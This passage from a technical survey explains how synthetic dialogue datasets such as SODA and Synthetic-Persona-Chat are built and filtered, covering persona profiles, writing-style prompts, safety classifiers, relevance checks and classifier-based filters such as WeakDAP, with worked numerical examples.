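Both collections more than doubled in size. The number of clusters grew by 71% for PersonaChat and 142% for Wikipedia, so some of the new sentences covered new subjects. The average PersonaChat cluster also grew from about 15 sentences to about 19, which suggests that many of its new sentences covered existing subjects. Jandaghi and colleagues interpret the greater length of the new sentences as a sign of detail. It could equally be a sign of wordiness, since the prompt asked for short sentences and the model wrote ones twice as long as PersonaChat's.

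### Building profiles and pairing speakers

A profile in Synthetic-Persona-Chat consists of five persona sentences. The program picks candidates at random and gives each one two tests before adding it.

The first test checks for contradictions using a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. If the profile already contains "I am a vegetarian" and the candidate is "I eat steak every Sunday", a language model writes the negation of each sentence, and the inference model checks whether either sentence implies the other's negation. Eating steak every Sunday implies not being a vegetarian, so the program rejects the candidate.

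In the second test, the program rejects the candidate as a repetition if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of any sentence already in the profile.

Jandaghi and colleagues define a profile as consistent if no group of its sentences implies that another is false, but their contradiction test compares only two sentences at a time. A profile containing "I have only one pet", "I have a doberman" and "My cat wakes me every morning" would pass, because any two of these sentences can be true together, even though all three can't. Random selection also ignores which traits tend to go together in real people.

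The program then pairs up profiles that have something in common, on the hypothesis that such people will have more engaging conversations. The similarity of two profiles U₁ and U₂ is the number of sentence pairs, one from each profile, that belong to the same cluster:

similarity(U₁, U₂) = |{(a, b) : a ∈ U₁, b ∈ U₂, a and b share a cluster}|

Two users can talk to each other if their score, the number of sentence pairs (one from each persona) that share a category, is greater than 2. For example, a pharmacist who has a doberman and lives by the sea could meet a truck driver who has two cats and lives in the mountains. They score 3 because both personas cover job, pets and home, even though the details differ. A single category can also be enough, because two users with two sentences each about pets form four matching pairs.

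Pairing reduces variety because it never puts two profiles with nothing in common in the same conversation. The dataset also reuses its profiles. It has about 5,000 of them and 20,000 two-person conversations, so each profile appears in eight conversations on average.

### Giving each user a writing style

A persona such as "I am a pharmacist" affects what a speaker talks about but hardly changes how they write. Jandaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble with less tangible traits, such as a sense of humour. In 2026, several projects dealt with writing style directly.

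While building PersonaFactory, Doan and colleagues found that a short persona has little effect on how a model rewrites a message. They had a model rewrite 800 user messages in the voice of an invented person, varying only the format of the person's description. Another model judged whether each rewrite had adopted the person's style and whether it still made the same request. One of the formats came from PersonaHub, a collection of a billion machine-written personas. SynthPAI, an earlier project, has longer profiles that include a note on writing style.

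| Description of the user | Words | Style adopted | Request kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| PersonaHub format | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| SynthPAI format | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| PersonaFactory format | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

PersonaFactory's profiles have separate fields for habits such as capital letters, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations and typos, along with a sample message. These long profiles contain far more information than the others, which explains much of their lead. When Doan and colleagues gave the SynthPAI format the same content and length, the two formats did equally well on style, but messages written from the separate fields preserved the request more often and read more naturally.

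The rewrites almost always followed instructions about emoji, but messages from personas meant to write short messages were barely shorter. The model also used greetings, slang and emoji several times more often than real users do. Limiting each message to two such markers largely solved this, but Doan and colleagues had already generated the released dataset without the limit. Restyling made model-written messages more varied and more like real typing, but it made messages from real people slightly less varied.

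*The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether style makes the data more useful. Its synthetic dialogues between a user and a service chatbot were meant to train a classifier that recognises the user's goal, or intent, such as reserving a hotel or finding a bus.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote each dialogue in pieces of one to five exchanges. Its prompt contained a definition of the intent, the conversation so far, and up to two kinds of extra detail. Topic details were facts such as the destination or the number of travellers. Style details described how the user writes, such as in polite and grammatical questions, a few keywords, slang with occasional emoji, or aggressive demands. A language model proposed these styles, and the researchers checked and refined them.

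Abbasiantaeb and colleagues generated 1,000 dialogues for each combination of details and trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and DistilRoBERTa, on them. They tested both models on two sets of messages from people: EIC, which came from a real trip-planning service, and SGD, a public research dataset. The table shows how often the models identified the right intent.

| Details in the prompt | Llama, EIC | Llama, SGD | DistilRoBERTa, EIC | DistilRoBERTa, SGD |
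|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.0% | 74.8% | 63.4% | 79.5% |
| Topic only | 71.5% | 76.6% | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Style only | 75.1% | 78.1% | 66.2% | 81.3% |
| Both | 72.2% | 77.4% | 67.1% | 78.5% |

Style details helped in every case. Topic details helped Llama but hurt DistilRoBERTa, and adding them to style details lowered the score in three of four cases. With larger datasets and a filtering step, Llama reached 76.5% on EIC and 81.7% on SGD. Training on human-labelled data gave 84.3% and 87.5%.

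The researchers think that varied styles stop a classifier from relying on superficial features of the writing. To test how strongly classifiers rely on these features, they trained one on synthetic data only and another on a mixture in which two intents had only synthetic examples and the rest had human ones. The average F1 score for those two intents, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.84 with the first classifier and 0.38 with the second. The second classifier had apparently learned to associate machine-like prose with the two intents, so it often failed to recognise them when a person expressed them.

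Developers can also add style after generating the messages. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues had a model paraphrase real users' messages, then trained other models to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. These models could then make synthetic messages sound more human. Including a style in the generation prompt worked better than restyling in three of four comparisons, and one of the restyling models changed the user's intent in about 7% of cases.

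The poor result for topics doesn't show that SODA's situations are unnecessary. In the dialogues Abbasiantaeb and colleagues studied, the intent already determines what the conversation is about, and the topic details mostly change names and numbers. In a chat between friends, the situation supplies the whole subject. They also tested only one generator and one task.

A smaller experiment separates the effects of personas and style more clearly. Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi (2026), in *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems*, simulated people answering questions about travel in Japanese. In one condition, ten handwritten personas each gave ten interviews. In another, GPT-4o wrote 100 new personas using the ten as examples, and each new persona gave one interview. The new personas increased the number of different content words from 1,917 to 2,282,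 but the length of the answers varied slightly less, with the standard deviation falling from 7.7 words to 7.0.

Nakano and colleagues then told the model to make half of the personas long-winded and half concise, and the standard deviation rose to 18.2 words. But about two-thirds of the variance came from the difference between the two groups, whose answers averaged 51 and 21 words. The instruction had mostly produced two types of speaker, whereas real people would be spread across the whole range.

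### Seeds that a model wrote

SODA's seeds come from outside the prompt, but language models wrote most of their source, ATOMIC-10x. West and colleagues chose 100 events from an older, human-written collection and showed them to GPT-3 ten at a time, and GPT-3 wrote 165,000 new events. A smaller version of the model then wrote ten possible tails for each pair of event and relation, about 11.5 million in all. Removing duplicates and fragments, about 44% of the total, left 6.46 million triples.

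GPT-3 produced many more situations than the 6,200 events in the human-written collection, but a narrower range of feelings. For the relation xReact, which describes how someone feels after an event, ATOMIC-10x has over a million triples but only about 2,000 different reactions, while the human-written collection has about 12,000 in 62,000 triples. Part of the gap is due to phrasing, since the human-written reactions were more than twice as long on average. Still, SODA inherited the narrower set. It has 385,000 conversations based on about 1,700 descriptions of emotions, or roughly 226 for each.

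Machine-written seeds can also be wrong. Human raters accepted 78.5% of the triples in the unfiltered ATOMIC-10x, compared with 86.8% of those in the human-written collection.

Personas written by a language model can also carry stereotypes. When Doan and colleagues first generated personas, those from Switzerland were mostly watchmakers and software engineers. They then wrote their own lists of 177 countries and 575 occupations and had the program combine them at random. This removed the stereotype because the model no longer chose the combinations, but it also erased real differences between countries.

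Even so, machine-written seeds are better than none, because a program can remove duplicates among short events with very little computation. Recognising that two long conversations are essentially the same is much harder.

More detailed seeds do not necessarily add variety. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) gave two models 100 creative writing tasks along with personas from PersonaHub. Some personas were detailed, such as a PR manager with a particular knowledge of influencers' press releases, and others were cut to their first few words, such as "a PR manager". The researchers measured repetition by compressing the answers, since repetitive text compresses further.

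For DeepSeek-V3, the compression ratio fell from 2.36 without a persona to 2.30 with a short one and 2.27 with a detailed one. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 2.77 to 2.71 with either kind of persona. Asking Llama for shorter answers, with no persona, lowered the ratio to 2.57. The texts were single pieces of writing, so the effect on dialogues could be different.

Different situations can still lead to the same kind of conversation. In another SODA example, the seed says that PersonX takes on a lot of work and feels pressured. GPT-3.5 turned this into a story about Yamir, a student with too many commitments. Yamir complains to Lily, Lily recommends saying "no" more often, and Yamir agrees and thanks her for the talk. Madeleine's conversation follows the same pattern, although neither seed mentions advice or thanks: she shares a worry, her coach reassures her, and she thanks him for the talk.

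## Cleaning the output with rules and safety classifiers

Kim and colleagues generated 2.2 million raw conversations for SODA and published 1,486,896 of them. Before publication, a program applied four simple rules, two safety classifiers and a relevance check, and then replaced the speakers' names. Some filters removed broken text, while others removed good conversations that didn't suit the dataset.

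### Format, length and speakers

A search for faulty text patterns, such as repetition and missing speaker labels, removed 6.3% of the conversations. GPT-3.5 writes the whole exchange as one block of text, which needs labels to separate the speakers. If "Coach:" is missing, the coach's reply becomes part of Madeleine's turn, and a student model trained on the result would learn to answer itself. Repetition is harder to judge because people also repeat themselves when nobody is listening, so a strict pattern will remove some realistic conversations along with those where the model got stuck in a loop.

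The next rule removed conversations with fewer than four turns or more than twenty (5.7%). Many real conversations fall outside those limits. Asking a neighbour whether a parcel has arrived may take two turns, and the average Topical-Chat dialogue would exceed SODA's upper limit.

Removing conversations with more than two speakers caused the largest loss, 11.3%. Kim and colleagues say that their method also naturally produces group conversations, and they removed them only because they wanted a two-speaker dataset. When2Speak generated group conversations on purpose.

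Another 5.6% had a speaker who wasn't human, such as a dog, a broomstick or an imaginary friend. The program looked for these in three steps, leaving the most expensive until last:

1. It checked whether the speaker's label contained a name from its list of common names.
2. If not, it looked for words that indicate a person, such as "mom", "teacher" or "Mr."
3. If it found none, it asked GPT-3.5 whether the label referred to a person.

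A dog labelled only "Max" would presumably pass the first step. Kim and colleagues call the rejected conversations "whimsical, but unrealistic". That description fits the broomstick, but children do talk to imaginary friends, and the rule removes some of the more playful material from a dataset that would benefit from it.

*SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) used GPT-4 to audit 10,000 of the published dialogues and still found a few with one or three speakers.

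### Two safety classifiers

The first safety filter was Canary, a classifier that Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) had trained in an earlier project, *ProsocialDialog*, on conversations in which GPT-3 generates something objectionable and a crowdworker replies constructively. Three annotators judged whether each of GPT-3's contributions was casual, needed caution or needed intervention. "Needs intervention" means that a person has to act, for example in a medical emergency or other imminent danger. For SODA, the program discarded the conversations that Canary put in this class, 4.3% of the dataset, and kept those it classified as only needing caution.

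The labels describe what a chatbot should do next, not how good the conversation is. If one friend describes chest pains and the other tells him to call an ambulance, the filter removes the dialogue because the situation needs intervention, even though the dialogue is a good one. A student model trained on the remaining data will see few examples of people handling an emergency well.

Canary also makes mistakes. Its best version labeled 77.1% of the test examples correctly, and its developers warn that it may flag casual talk. Most of SODA is casual, so even a low rate of false alarms could account for much of what the filter removed. For example, if 2% of the conversations needed intervention and Canary found all of them, more than half of the 4.3% it flagged would be false alarms.

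The second filter was Rewire, a commercial web service that scores text for harmful content. The program discarded the roughly 1% of conversations that scored above 0.5 for violence, hate or sexually explicit content. ActiveFence, a content-moderation company, has since bought Rewire. Others can repeat this step only if the company still offers the same model, whereas Canary's developers released theirs.

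Toxicity classifiers can label a reply offensive when it is objecting to something offensive. *ProsocialDialog* tested two versions of a chatbot on offensive comments from Reddit. The version that wrote a social rule before replying disagreed with 38.7% of the comments, compared with 14.8% for the version that only replied. But a classifier also labelled 19.3% of the first version's replies offensive, compared with 6.0% of the second's. The researchers suspect that the classifier reacted to certain words in sentences such as one saying it is wrong to think of gay people as animals, and failed to account for the word "wrong". They had already warned that crude filters can block harmless conversations about gender or race, and so exclude the people those conversations concern.

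Filtering for toxicity therefore risks removing objections to prejudice along with expressions of it. It also lets some harmful text through. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no detector catches everything, and GPT-4 flagged a small number of antisocial replies in the audit.

### Checking relevance to the seed

The relevance check used GPT-3.5 to test whether a conversation was still related to its seed. For Madeleine, the program gave the model her story and asked, "Madeleine moves a step closer to the goal, is this true?" The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unknown".

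The program didn't let the model write its answer freely. It ranked the three options by perplexity, adjusted for how likely each answer was without the story:

score(answer) = ln p(answer | story, question) − ln p(answer | question)

The adjustment keeps the program from choosing "yes" just because models often generate it. Suppose the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "unknown" are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 without the story, and 0.66, 0.12 and 0.22 with it. "Yes" is still the most likely answer, but the program chooses "unknown" because the story more than doubles its probability and raises that of "yes" by only a tenth.

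About 95% of the conversations passed, and Kim and colleagues discarded the rest. They then asked people to judge 100 randomly chosen pairs of story and dialogue, with three annotators per pair. By majority vote, 88% of the pairs contained the seed knowledge. The first version of the paper gives separate figures for the parts of the triple: 97% of the pairs contained the event and 86% the relation and tail. A whole triple can't be present more often than one of its parts, so the 88% and 86% must have been counted differently.

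GPT-3.5's "yes" answers about the event had a precision of 97%, meaning that people agreed with 97% of them. A program that always answered "yes" would have had the same precision, because 97 of the 100 pairs contained the event. The detailed scores imply that GPT-3.5 accepted all three pairs without the event and rejected three that had it. Three pairs without the event are too few to estimate how many the filter would catch in 2.2 million conversations, but the test gives no evidence that it caught any.

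Kim and colleagues also asked the model about the relation and tail, and only 68% of the conversations passed. In the human-checked sample, the model missed the relation and tail in 27 of the 86 pairs where people found them, so they filtered on the event alone. Requiring the whole triple would have left 1,003,595 conversations.

The check could also miss dialogue that contradicted the seed, because the prompt for the event question contained the story written from the seed but not the dialogue. In the invented example about the borrowed ladder, a story in which Priya bends the ladder would pass even if Tom apologises for the damage in the dialogue.

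### The percentages don't add up

Kim and colleagues report that 68.9% of the initial conversations remained. Dividing 1,486,896 by 2.2 million gives 67.6%, probably because the 2.2 million is rounded. A starting total of about 2,158,000 would give 68.9%. The percentages for the separate filters are harder to explain. The table shows how much would remain if each percentage referred to the starting total, and how much if it referred to the conversations left after the previous steps.

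| Filter | Removed | Left, if shares are of the starting total | Left, if shares are of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty patterns | 6.3% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Too few or too many turns | 5.7% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| More than two speakers | 11.3% | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Non-human speakers | 5.6% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| Canary | 4.3% | 66.8% | 70.8% |
| Rewire | about 1% | 65.8% | 70.1% |
| Relevance check | about 5% | 60.8% | 66.6% |

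Neither calculation gives 68.9%. The step-by-step version comes closer but falls short by about 50,000 conversations, too many for rounding to explain. One possible explanation is that the researchers ran several filters on the same conversations, so a 25-turn chat between two people and a dog would count under three rules but be removed only once.

Without knowing how much the filters overlap, nobody can work out how many conversations would return if one filter were dropped. Dropping the two-speaker rule, for example, might bring back nearly 250,000, or far fewer if many of them also failed another test.

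### Replacing the names

After filtering, the program replaced every name in the conversations with one chosen at random from the 10,000 most common names in US social security records. These names cover 95% of applicants from 1990 to 2021. The seeds had used only 1,000 names.

Kim and colleagues took the idea from *Hi, my name is Martha* (Smith and Williams, 2021), a study in which two copies of the chatbot BlenderBot held about a million conversations with each other. One copy introduced itself with a name typical of a particular gender or ethnic group. Words such as "mall", "fashion" and "waitress" were unusually common in conversations after a woman's name, as were "finance", "poker" and "engineering" after a man's name. The other copy's first reply often commented on the name, and 96% of the comments containing "real name" followed names associated with Black Americans.

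The effect was small on average, with a classifier that guessed the speaker's gender from the conversation doing at most about 1.5 percentage points better than chance. But Smith and Williams found that larger models tended to show more gender bias, and that training on conversations with randomly replaced names reduced it. Replacing names works because it breaks the statistical link between a name and what its owner talks about. If "Danielle" is as likely as "Josh" to discuss poker in the training data, a student model has no statistical basis for associating the name with poker.

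The program changed the names but not the pronouns, so a character written as David may now have a name usually given to girls and still be "he". In the audit, GPT-4 often reported this as an error. Mendonça and colleagues put these reports in their own category so that users could ignore them, and pointed out that a name doesn't determine a person's pronouns. The mismatches may help weaken the association between names and gender, but they can leave a reader unsure who "he" is.

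Replacing names can't remove stereotypes that don't depend on them. If GPT-3.5 wrote a mother who does all the cooking, changing her name doesn't change her role. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of common names may misrepresent marginalised groups.

### How much raw output is unusable?

Filtering removed about 31% of SODA's raw conversations. Many of these were group conversations, and the safety classifier Canary probably flagged some of the others by mistake, so 31% is not GPT-3.5's error rate.

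Rejection rates in other projects can be much higher. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) generated requests to a software assistant and the correct function call for each. A function call is a structured command, such as one that looks up a share price on a given date. While they were developing their pipeline, typically 20% to 50% of the items at a given stage failed an automatic check or an informal review by a person. If three stages each rejected 30% of the items they received, only 34% of the original items would remain.

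The figure is rough and predates the researchers' improvements to their prompts and thresholds, and the rate varied by stage and function type. They responded by building the checks into generation. For each function call, a model wrote five candidate requests in each of five rounds, and a judge tested whether each request justified the call. The judge's reasons for rejecting candidates helped guide the next round.

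A low rejection rate can mean good output or an easy test, so these rates don't show that GPT-3.5 in 2022 wrote cleaner data than the newer pipeline. A function call can be checked in detail, and a single wrong date makes it unusable. SODA's rules were much less strict. Dialogue often fails strict rules too, as Penzo and colleagues' one-pass group conversations did.

### Conversations that pass every rule

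In one published SODA conversation, Yasmine tells her wife that she may not find a new job that pays as much as her current one. In her next turn, she says that her current job doesn't pay that well. The conversation has two human speakers, and neither says anything harmful. To find the contradiction, a filter would have to compare the meanings of the two statements.

Implausible behaviour is just as hard to catch with rules. Mendonça and colleagues found a dialogue in which somebody spoils a surprise party. Every word in it may be ordinary, and only a reader who knows that the guest of honour isn't supposed to find out would see the fault.

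Dull conversations also pass the filters. In the audit, GPT-4 marked down many replies as unhelpful or vague, including some as short as "ok" and "sure". A rule could ban those words, but people often say them, and "sure" is sometimes the right answer.

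## Filters trained on a small number of human labels

Rules can check the number of speakers, but not whether a reply sounds happy or a claim about everyday life makes sense. People can judge these qualities, but hiring them to check millions of items would cancel out the savings from generating the data. Many projects therefore ask people to label a small sample, train a classifier on it, and use the classifier to judge the rest. This is a form of weak supervision, which uses cheap, imperfect labels in place of full human labelling.

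### WeakDAP step by step

*Weakly Supervised Data Augmentation Through Prompting for Dialogue Understanding* presents WeakDAP, which generates dialogue to train classifiers rather than chatbots. It is meant for cases where few labelled dialogues exist, and the classifier's task might be to recognise the emotion of each turn. Dialogues labelled by people are the gold data, and those with generated turns are the silver data.

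The main experiments used DailyDialog, which has 11,118 training dialogues and one of seven emotion labels for every turn. To imitate a shortage, the researchers kept only 1%, 5% or 10% of the dialogues, or roughly 110, 560 and 1,110. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Generate.** The program removes the last turn of a gold dialogue and asks GPT-J for a new one with a prescribed label. In one dialogue, Bob has a bad cough and Alice tells him to rest and not go out drinking. After the words "Bob in a neutral mood:", GPT-J wrote that he can't afford to do that. After "Bob in a surprised mood:", it wrote "What's that supposed to mean?"
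2. **Train.** A classifier learns from the gold and silver data together.
3. **Regenerate and filter.** The program generates a new set of turns from the gold dialogues, and the classifier predicts the label of each. If the prediction confidently differs from the prescribed label, the program drops the turn.
4. **Retrain.** A new classifier learns from the gold data and the remaining silver data.
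5. **Repeat or stop.** The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until the classifier's score has gone three rounds without improving by at least 0.005.

GPT-J's weights never change, so only the classifier can improve. The first classifier is trained on unfiltered silver data, including some of the mislabelled turns it is then used to find. The gold data are used again in every round, which should limit the effect of those wrong labels.

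### Why some mismatches stay

WeakDAP measures the classifier's confidence by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to class i, and the sum covers all the classes. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. Suppose the prompt asked for a neutral turn:

| Classifier's probabilities for the seven emotions | Entropy |
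|---|---|
| Happiness 90%, the rest spread evenly over the other six | 0.73 bits |
| Happiness 40%, neutral 35%, the other five 5% each | 2.14 bits |
| All seven equal | 2.81 bits |

The prediction in the first two rows is happiness, which doesn't match the prescribed label in either row. The first prediction is confident, and the second is close to a tie. WeakDAP drops the 80% of mismatched turns with the lowest entropy and keeps the rest.

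The researchers kept the uncertain mismatches for two reasons. A classifier trained on few examples makes mistakes, so the prescribed label may be right. They also hypothesised that the classifier would learn more from turns that are hard for it to classify than from easy ones, as earlier research on other kinds of data had suggested. However, because the cutoff is a percentage, a fifth of the mismatches stay even if the classifier is confident about all of them.

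On average, the filter shrank the training set from 2 times the size of the gold data to 1.8 times. Half of the unfiltered set was gold data, so the filter removed about a fifth of the generated dialogues. If those made up 80% of the mismatches, about a quarter of the new turns didn't match their labels.

### How much of a dialogue to replace

The researchers compared three ways of using GPT-J:

- **Last turn.** GPT-J rewrites only the final turn, so everything before it is real.
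- **All turns.** GPT-J writes a replacement for each turn after the opening, always from the real preceding turns. Each replacement ends a new, shorter dialogue, because the real turns that followed might no longer fit.
- **Whole trajectory.** GPT-J keeps each speaker's first turn and writes everything else, building on its own earlier turns.

Replacing the trajectory changes the original conversation the most. In one DailyDialog conversation, Bob is outraged that Alice's stir-fry had more meat than vegetables. GPT-J's version drops the argument. Alice mentions her father's cooking, and Bob replies that stir-fry was the only Asian food he had until he was ten, then contradicts himself by saying he never knew what it was called.

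Replacing the last turn worked best for recognising emotions in nearly every setting. In a plot of the generated data, dialogues with a replaced last turn lay among the real ones, while the rewritten trajectories formed a separate cluster. Replacing all turns generally did worst. It also made the dataset about six times as large as the gold data, so the amount of generated text may partly explain the poor scores.

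Including the real preceding dialogue in the prompt also helped. With 5% of the gold data, it led to an F1 score of 0.624, compared with 0.600 when the prompt contained ten unrelated turns with the right emotion.

### Results for emotions, dialogue acts and Spanish requests

Most turns in DailyDialog are neutral, so the researchers calculated F1 without that label. With 10% of the gold data and new, unfiltered last turns, the classifier scored 0.686. The best published result with all of the gold data was 0.641, from a different classifier. Filtering improved the results further in all three small-data settings.

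Scores were highest when generated dialogues brought the training set to twice the size of the gold data, and scores eventually fell in every setting as the researchers added more. When the training set is five times the size of the gold data, only a fifth of its dialogues are real.

The second task was to recognise dialogue acts, meaning whether a speaker is informing, questioning, directing someone, or committing to something. The F1 score again excludes the most common label.

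| Gold data used | Measure | Gold only | With generated turns | With WeakDAP filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Accuracy | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| 1% | F1 | 0.648 | 0.714 | 0.716 |
| 5% | Accuracy | 0.817 | 0.828 | 0.832 |
| 5% | F1 | 0.809 | 0.762 | 0.765 |
| 10% | Accuracy | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.842 |
| 10% | F1 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |

The filter added at most half a percentage point to any of these scores. With 5% of the gold data, F1 was clearly best without generated turns, even though adding them raised accuracy. The generated turns probably made the classifier better at the most common act and worse at the others. The 0.809 may also be partly due to a lucky sample, since it is higher than the score with twice as much gold data.

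The filter made a much bigger difference for single requests in Spanish, such as asking for a weather forecast. In this test, a 20-billion-parameter multilingual model wrote new requests from a mix of English and Spanish examples, and the classifier chose among 12 intents. The F1 score gives every intent equal weight, however rare it is.

| Spanish gold data used | Measure | Gold only | With generated requests | With WeakDAP filter |
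|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Accuracy | 0.572 | 0.737 | 0.834 |
| 1% | F1 | 0.164 | 0.316 | 0.495 |
| 5% | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| 5% | F1 | 0.417 | 0.641 | 0.715 |
| 10% | Accuracy | 0.942 | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| 10% | F1 | 0.588 | 0.772 | 0.905 |

With all 3,617 Spanish training requests and no generated data, accuracy was 0.988 and F1 was 0.889. The filtered data at 10% therefore beat the full human set on rare intents. This result isn't very stable, because giving the generator all the English examples instead of a tenth of them lowered F1 from 0.905 to 0.846. Still, a filter built from a few dozen Spanish requests raised accuracy by almost ten points, far more than filtering did on any DailyDialog act.

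### Newer tests of label matching

A prompted language model can now do the checking without task-specific training. When Abbasiantaeb and colleagues generated dialogues between users and a service chatbot, they asked GPT-4.1 to identify the intent of each user turn and dropped the turn if the answer differed from the intended one. This removed 7% of the turns in one dataset and 9% in the other. For dialogues generated without style or topic details, filtering raised the accuracy of the trained classifiers by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points. GPT-4.1 was a useful filter even though its F1 score, averaged over the intents, was only 0.64 on real messages from the trip-planning service.

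Dropping mismatches can also do harm. Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sets of intents in *How DDAIR you?*. They gave a model two real examples of each intent and had it write ten more. They counted a new sentence as a mismatch if its embedding was closer to the average embedding of another intent's real examples than to that of its own. They then either dropped the mismatches or asked the model to rewrite them up to three times. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for classifiers trained on sentences from Mistral 7B, with one of the three embedding models tested.

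| Treatment of mismatches | Banking, 77 intents | Ten domains, 150 intents | Hospital reception, 8 intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 56.6 | 75.8 | 62.2 |
| Drop | 51.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |
| Rewrite | 57.1 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

The banking intents are narrow and similar. One is about where a card is accepted and another is about which countries the bank supports, so a good question about one can look like the other. Dropping such sentences also leaves some intents with far fewer examples than others, which rewriting avoids. The hospital intents are broad categories such as "inform" and "suggest". Mistral's sentences failed to match these much more often, and dropping the mismatches usually worked best.

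The filter also needs enough labeled examples. With five real examples of each intent instead of two, the loss from dropping banking sentences shrank from 5.5 points to 0.7. WeakDAP's labels are emotions and dialogue acts, which are broad like the hospital intents, so its results may not apply to a long list of narrow labels.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines models that are repeatedly retrained on their own filtered output. In one experiment, a model first trained on 500 images of handwritten digits produced much clearer digits after 40 filtered rounds, while without a filter its output deteriorated badly. But the paper's mathematical analysis, which uses linear regression, predicts that a model will eventually drift towards the kinds of output the filter is more likely to accept. It also predicts that the early gains will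 level off, and may reverse, unless the filter is unbiased.

WeakDAP is less prone to reinforcing its own mistakes because it never retrains GPT-J and reuses the gold data in every round. But its classifier still selects part of its own training data. If the classifier mistook sarcasm for happiness, it would tend to keep sarcastic turns labelled "happy" and drop those labelled "angry", which would reinforce the mistake. Stopping when the score levels off limits the number of rounds but doesn't correct the error.

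### A critic for everyday facts

WeakDAP's classifier checks each turn against a label in the prompt. West and colleagues needed to judge whether machine-written facts about everyday life were plausible, which is a broader question. Their trained classifier became a template for later filters, although many of those use prompted language models instead.

Researchers took a random sample of 10,000 triples from ATOMIC-10x, the collection that supplied SODA's seeds, and had one person judge each triple. Triples were acceptable if they were often or sometimes true, and unacceptable if they were far-fetched or made no sense. The researchers used 8,000 of the judgements to train RoBERTa-Large, a language model well suited to classification, and the rest to tune and test it. The classifier worked best when they first trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

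West and colleagues describe the combination of generator and critic with a formula:

P(x) ∝ P_L(x|p) · A(x)

- **x** is a possible output, here a triple.
- **p** is the prompt.
- **P_L(x|p)** is the probability that GPT-3 writes x after that prompt. The L stands for "loose teacher", West and colleagues' term for GPT-3 without a critic.
- **A(x)** is the critic's verdict, 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable.
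- **P(x)** is the probability of x from the "critical teacher", meaning GPT-3 and the critic together.
- **∝** means "is proportional to". Setting some probabilities to zero leaves a total below 1, so the others have to be scaled up.

Suppose GPT-3 completes "X cannot find his shirt; as a result, X..." with "looks in the laundry" with probability 0.5, "is wearing a shirt" with 0.3, and "is late for work" with 0.2. The critic rejects the second completion. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.7, gives about 0.71 for the first and 0.29 for the third. The first is still two and a half times as likely as the third. Such a critic can only remove outputs, so it can't add a good fact that GPT-3 would never write.

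In practice, the program generates the triples, scores each one with the critic, and deletes those that score below a chosen cutoff, without calculating any of these probabilities.

The critic detected two kinds of error. Some triples are odd in themselves, such as one in which a person "has a fire in the bath". In others, like the missing shirt, each half makes sense alone but the two don't fit together. To test whether the critic detected the second kind, West and colleagues compared it with a version that couldn't relate the two halves. On a measure of ranking acceptable triples above unacceptable ones, the full critic scored 94.0, the restricted one 87.1 and random ranking 79.3. Nearly half of the improvement over chance therefore came from comparing the halves. A filter for conversations would need the same ability to find contradictions between turns.

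### Losing good items to remove bad ones

The critic scores each triple. West and colleagues tried several cutoffs and had people judge a sample of the triples that remained. The figures in the last two columns come from multiplying the size of each set by its acceptance rate. The "other" items include a few that the judges couldn't assess.

| Triples kept | Acceptable | Acceptable items | Other items |
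|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (no filter) | 78.5% | 5.10 million | 1.40 million |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.51 million | 0.59 million |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.03 million | 0.37 million |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.86 million | 0.14 million |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.41 million | 0.09 million |

The strictest filter removed about 1.3 million bad triples and 2.7 million acceptable ones. With each step, a larger share of the removed triples were acceptable. Cutting the set from 6.5 million to 5.1 million removed more bad triples than acceptable ones, while cutting it from 3.0 million to 2.5 million removed about nine acceptable triples for every bad one.

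Whether discarding so many triples is worthwhile depends on the use. West and colleagues could afford it because generating another triple cost about a tenth of a cent, and their student models did best when trained on the most strictly filtered set. They also found that strict filtering could make up for a weaker generator. Only 64.7% of the triples from a smaller model, T5-11B, were acceptable, but keeping the 30% rated best by a critic trained on 1,400 judgements raised this to 92.2%.

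Even a perfectly accurate filter can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a simple statistical model in which the filter measures the error in each generated answer exactly. When further training updated only some of the model's parameters, tightening the filter first reduced the prediction error and then increased it. A stricter filter leaves fewer examples, and those that remain can be less typical of the task.

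West and colleagues found that filtering made their collection less repetitive, although it might have been expected to leave a lot of safe, similar facts. They counted the triples that would remain after removing those that shared much of their wording with another triple for the same event and relation. These distinct triples made up 68% of the unfiltered collection and 80% of the most strictly filtered version, although their number fell from 4.38 million to 2.00 million. West and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may fall back on common sentence patterns when it writes inconsistent facts, which would make those facts both repetitive and easy for the critic to recognise. They call the result surprising and say it needs further study.

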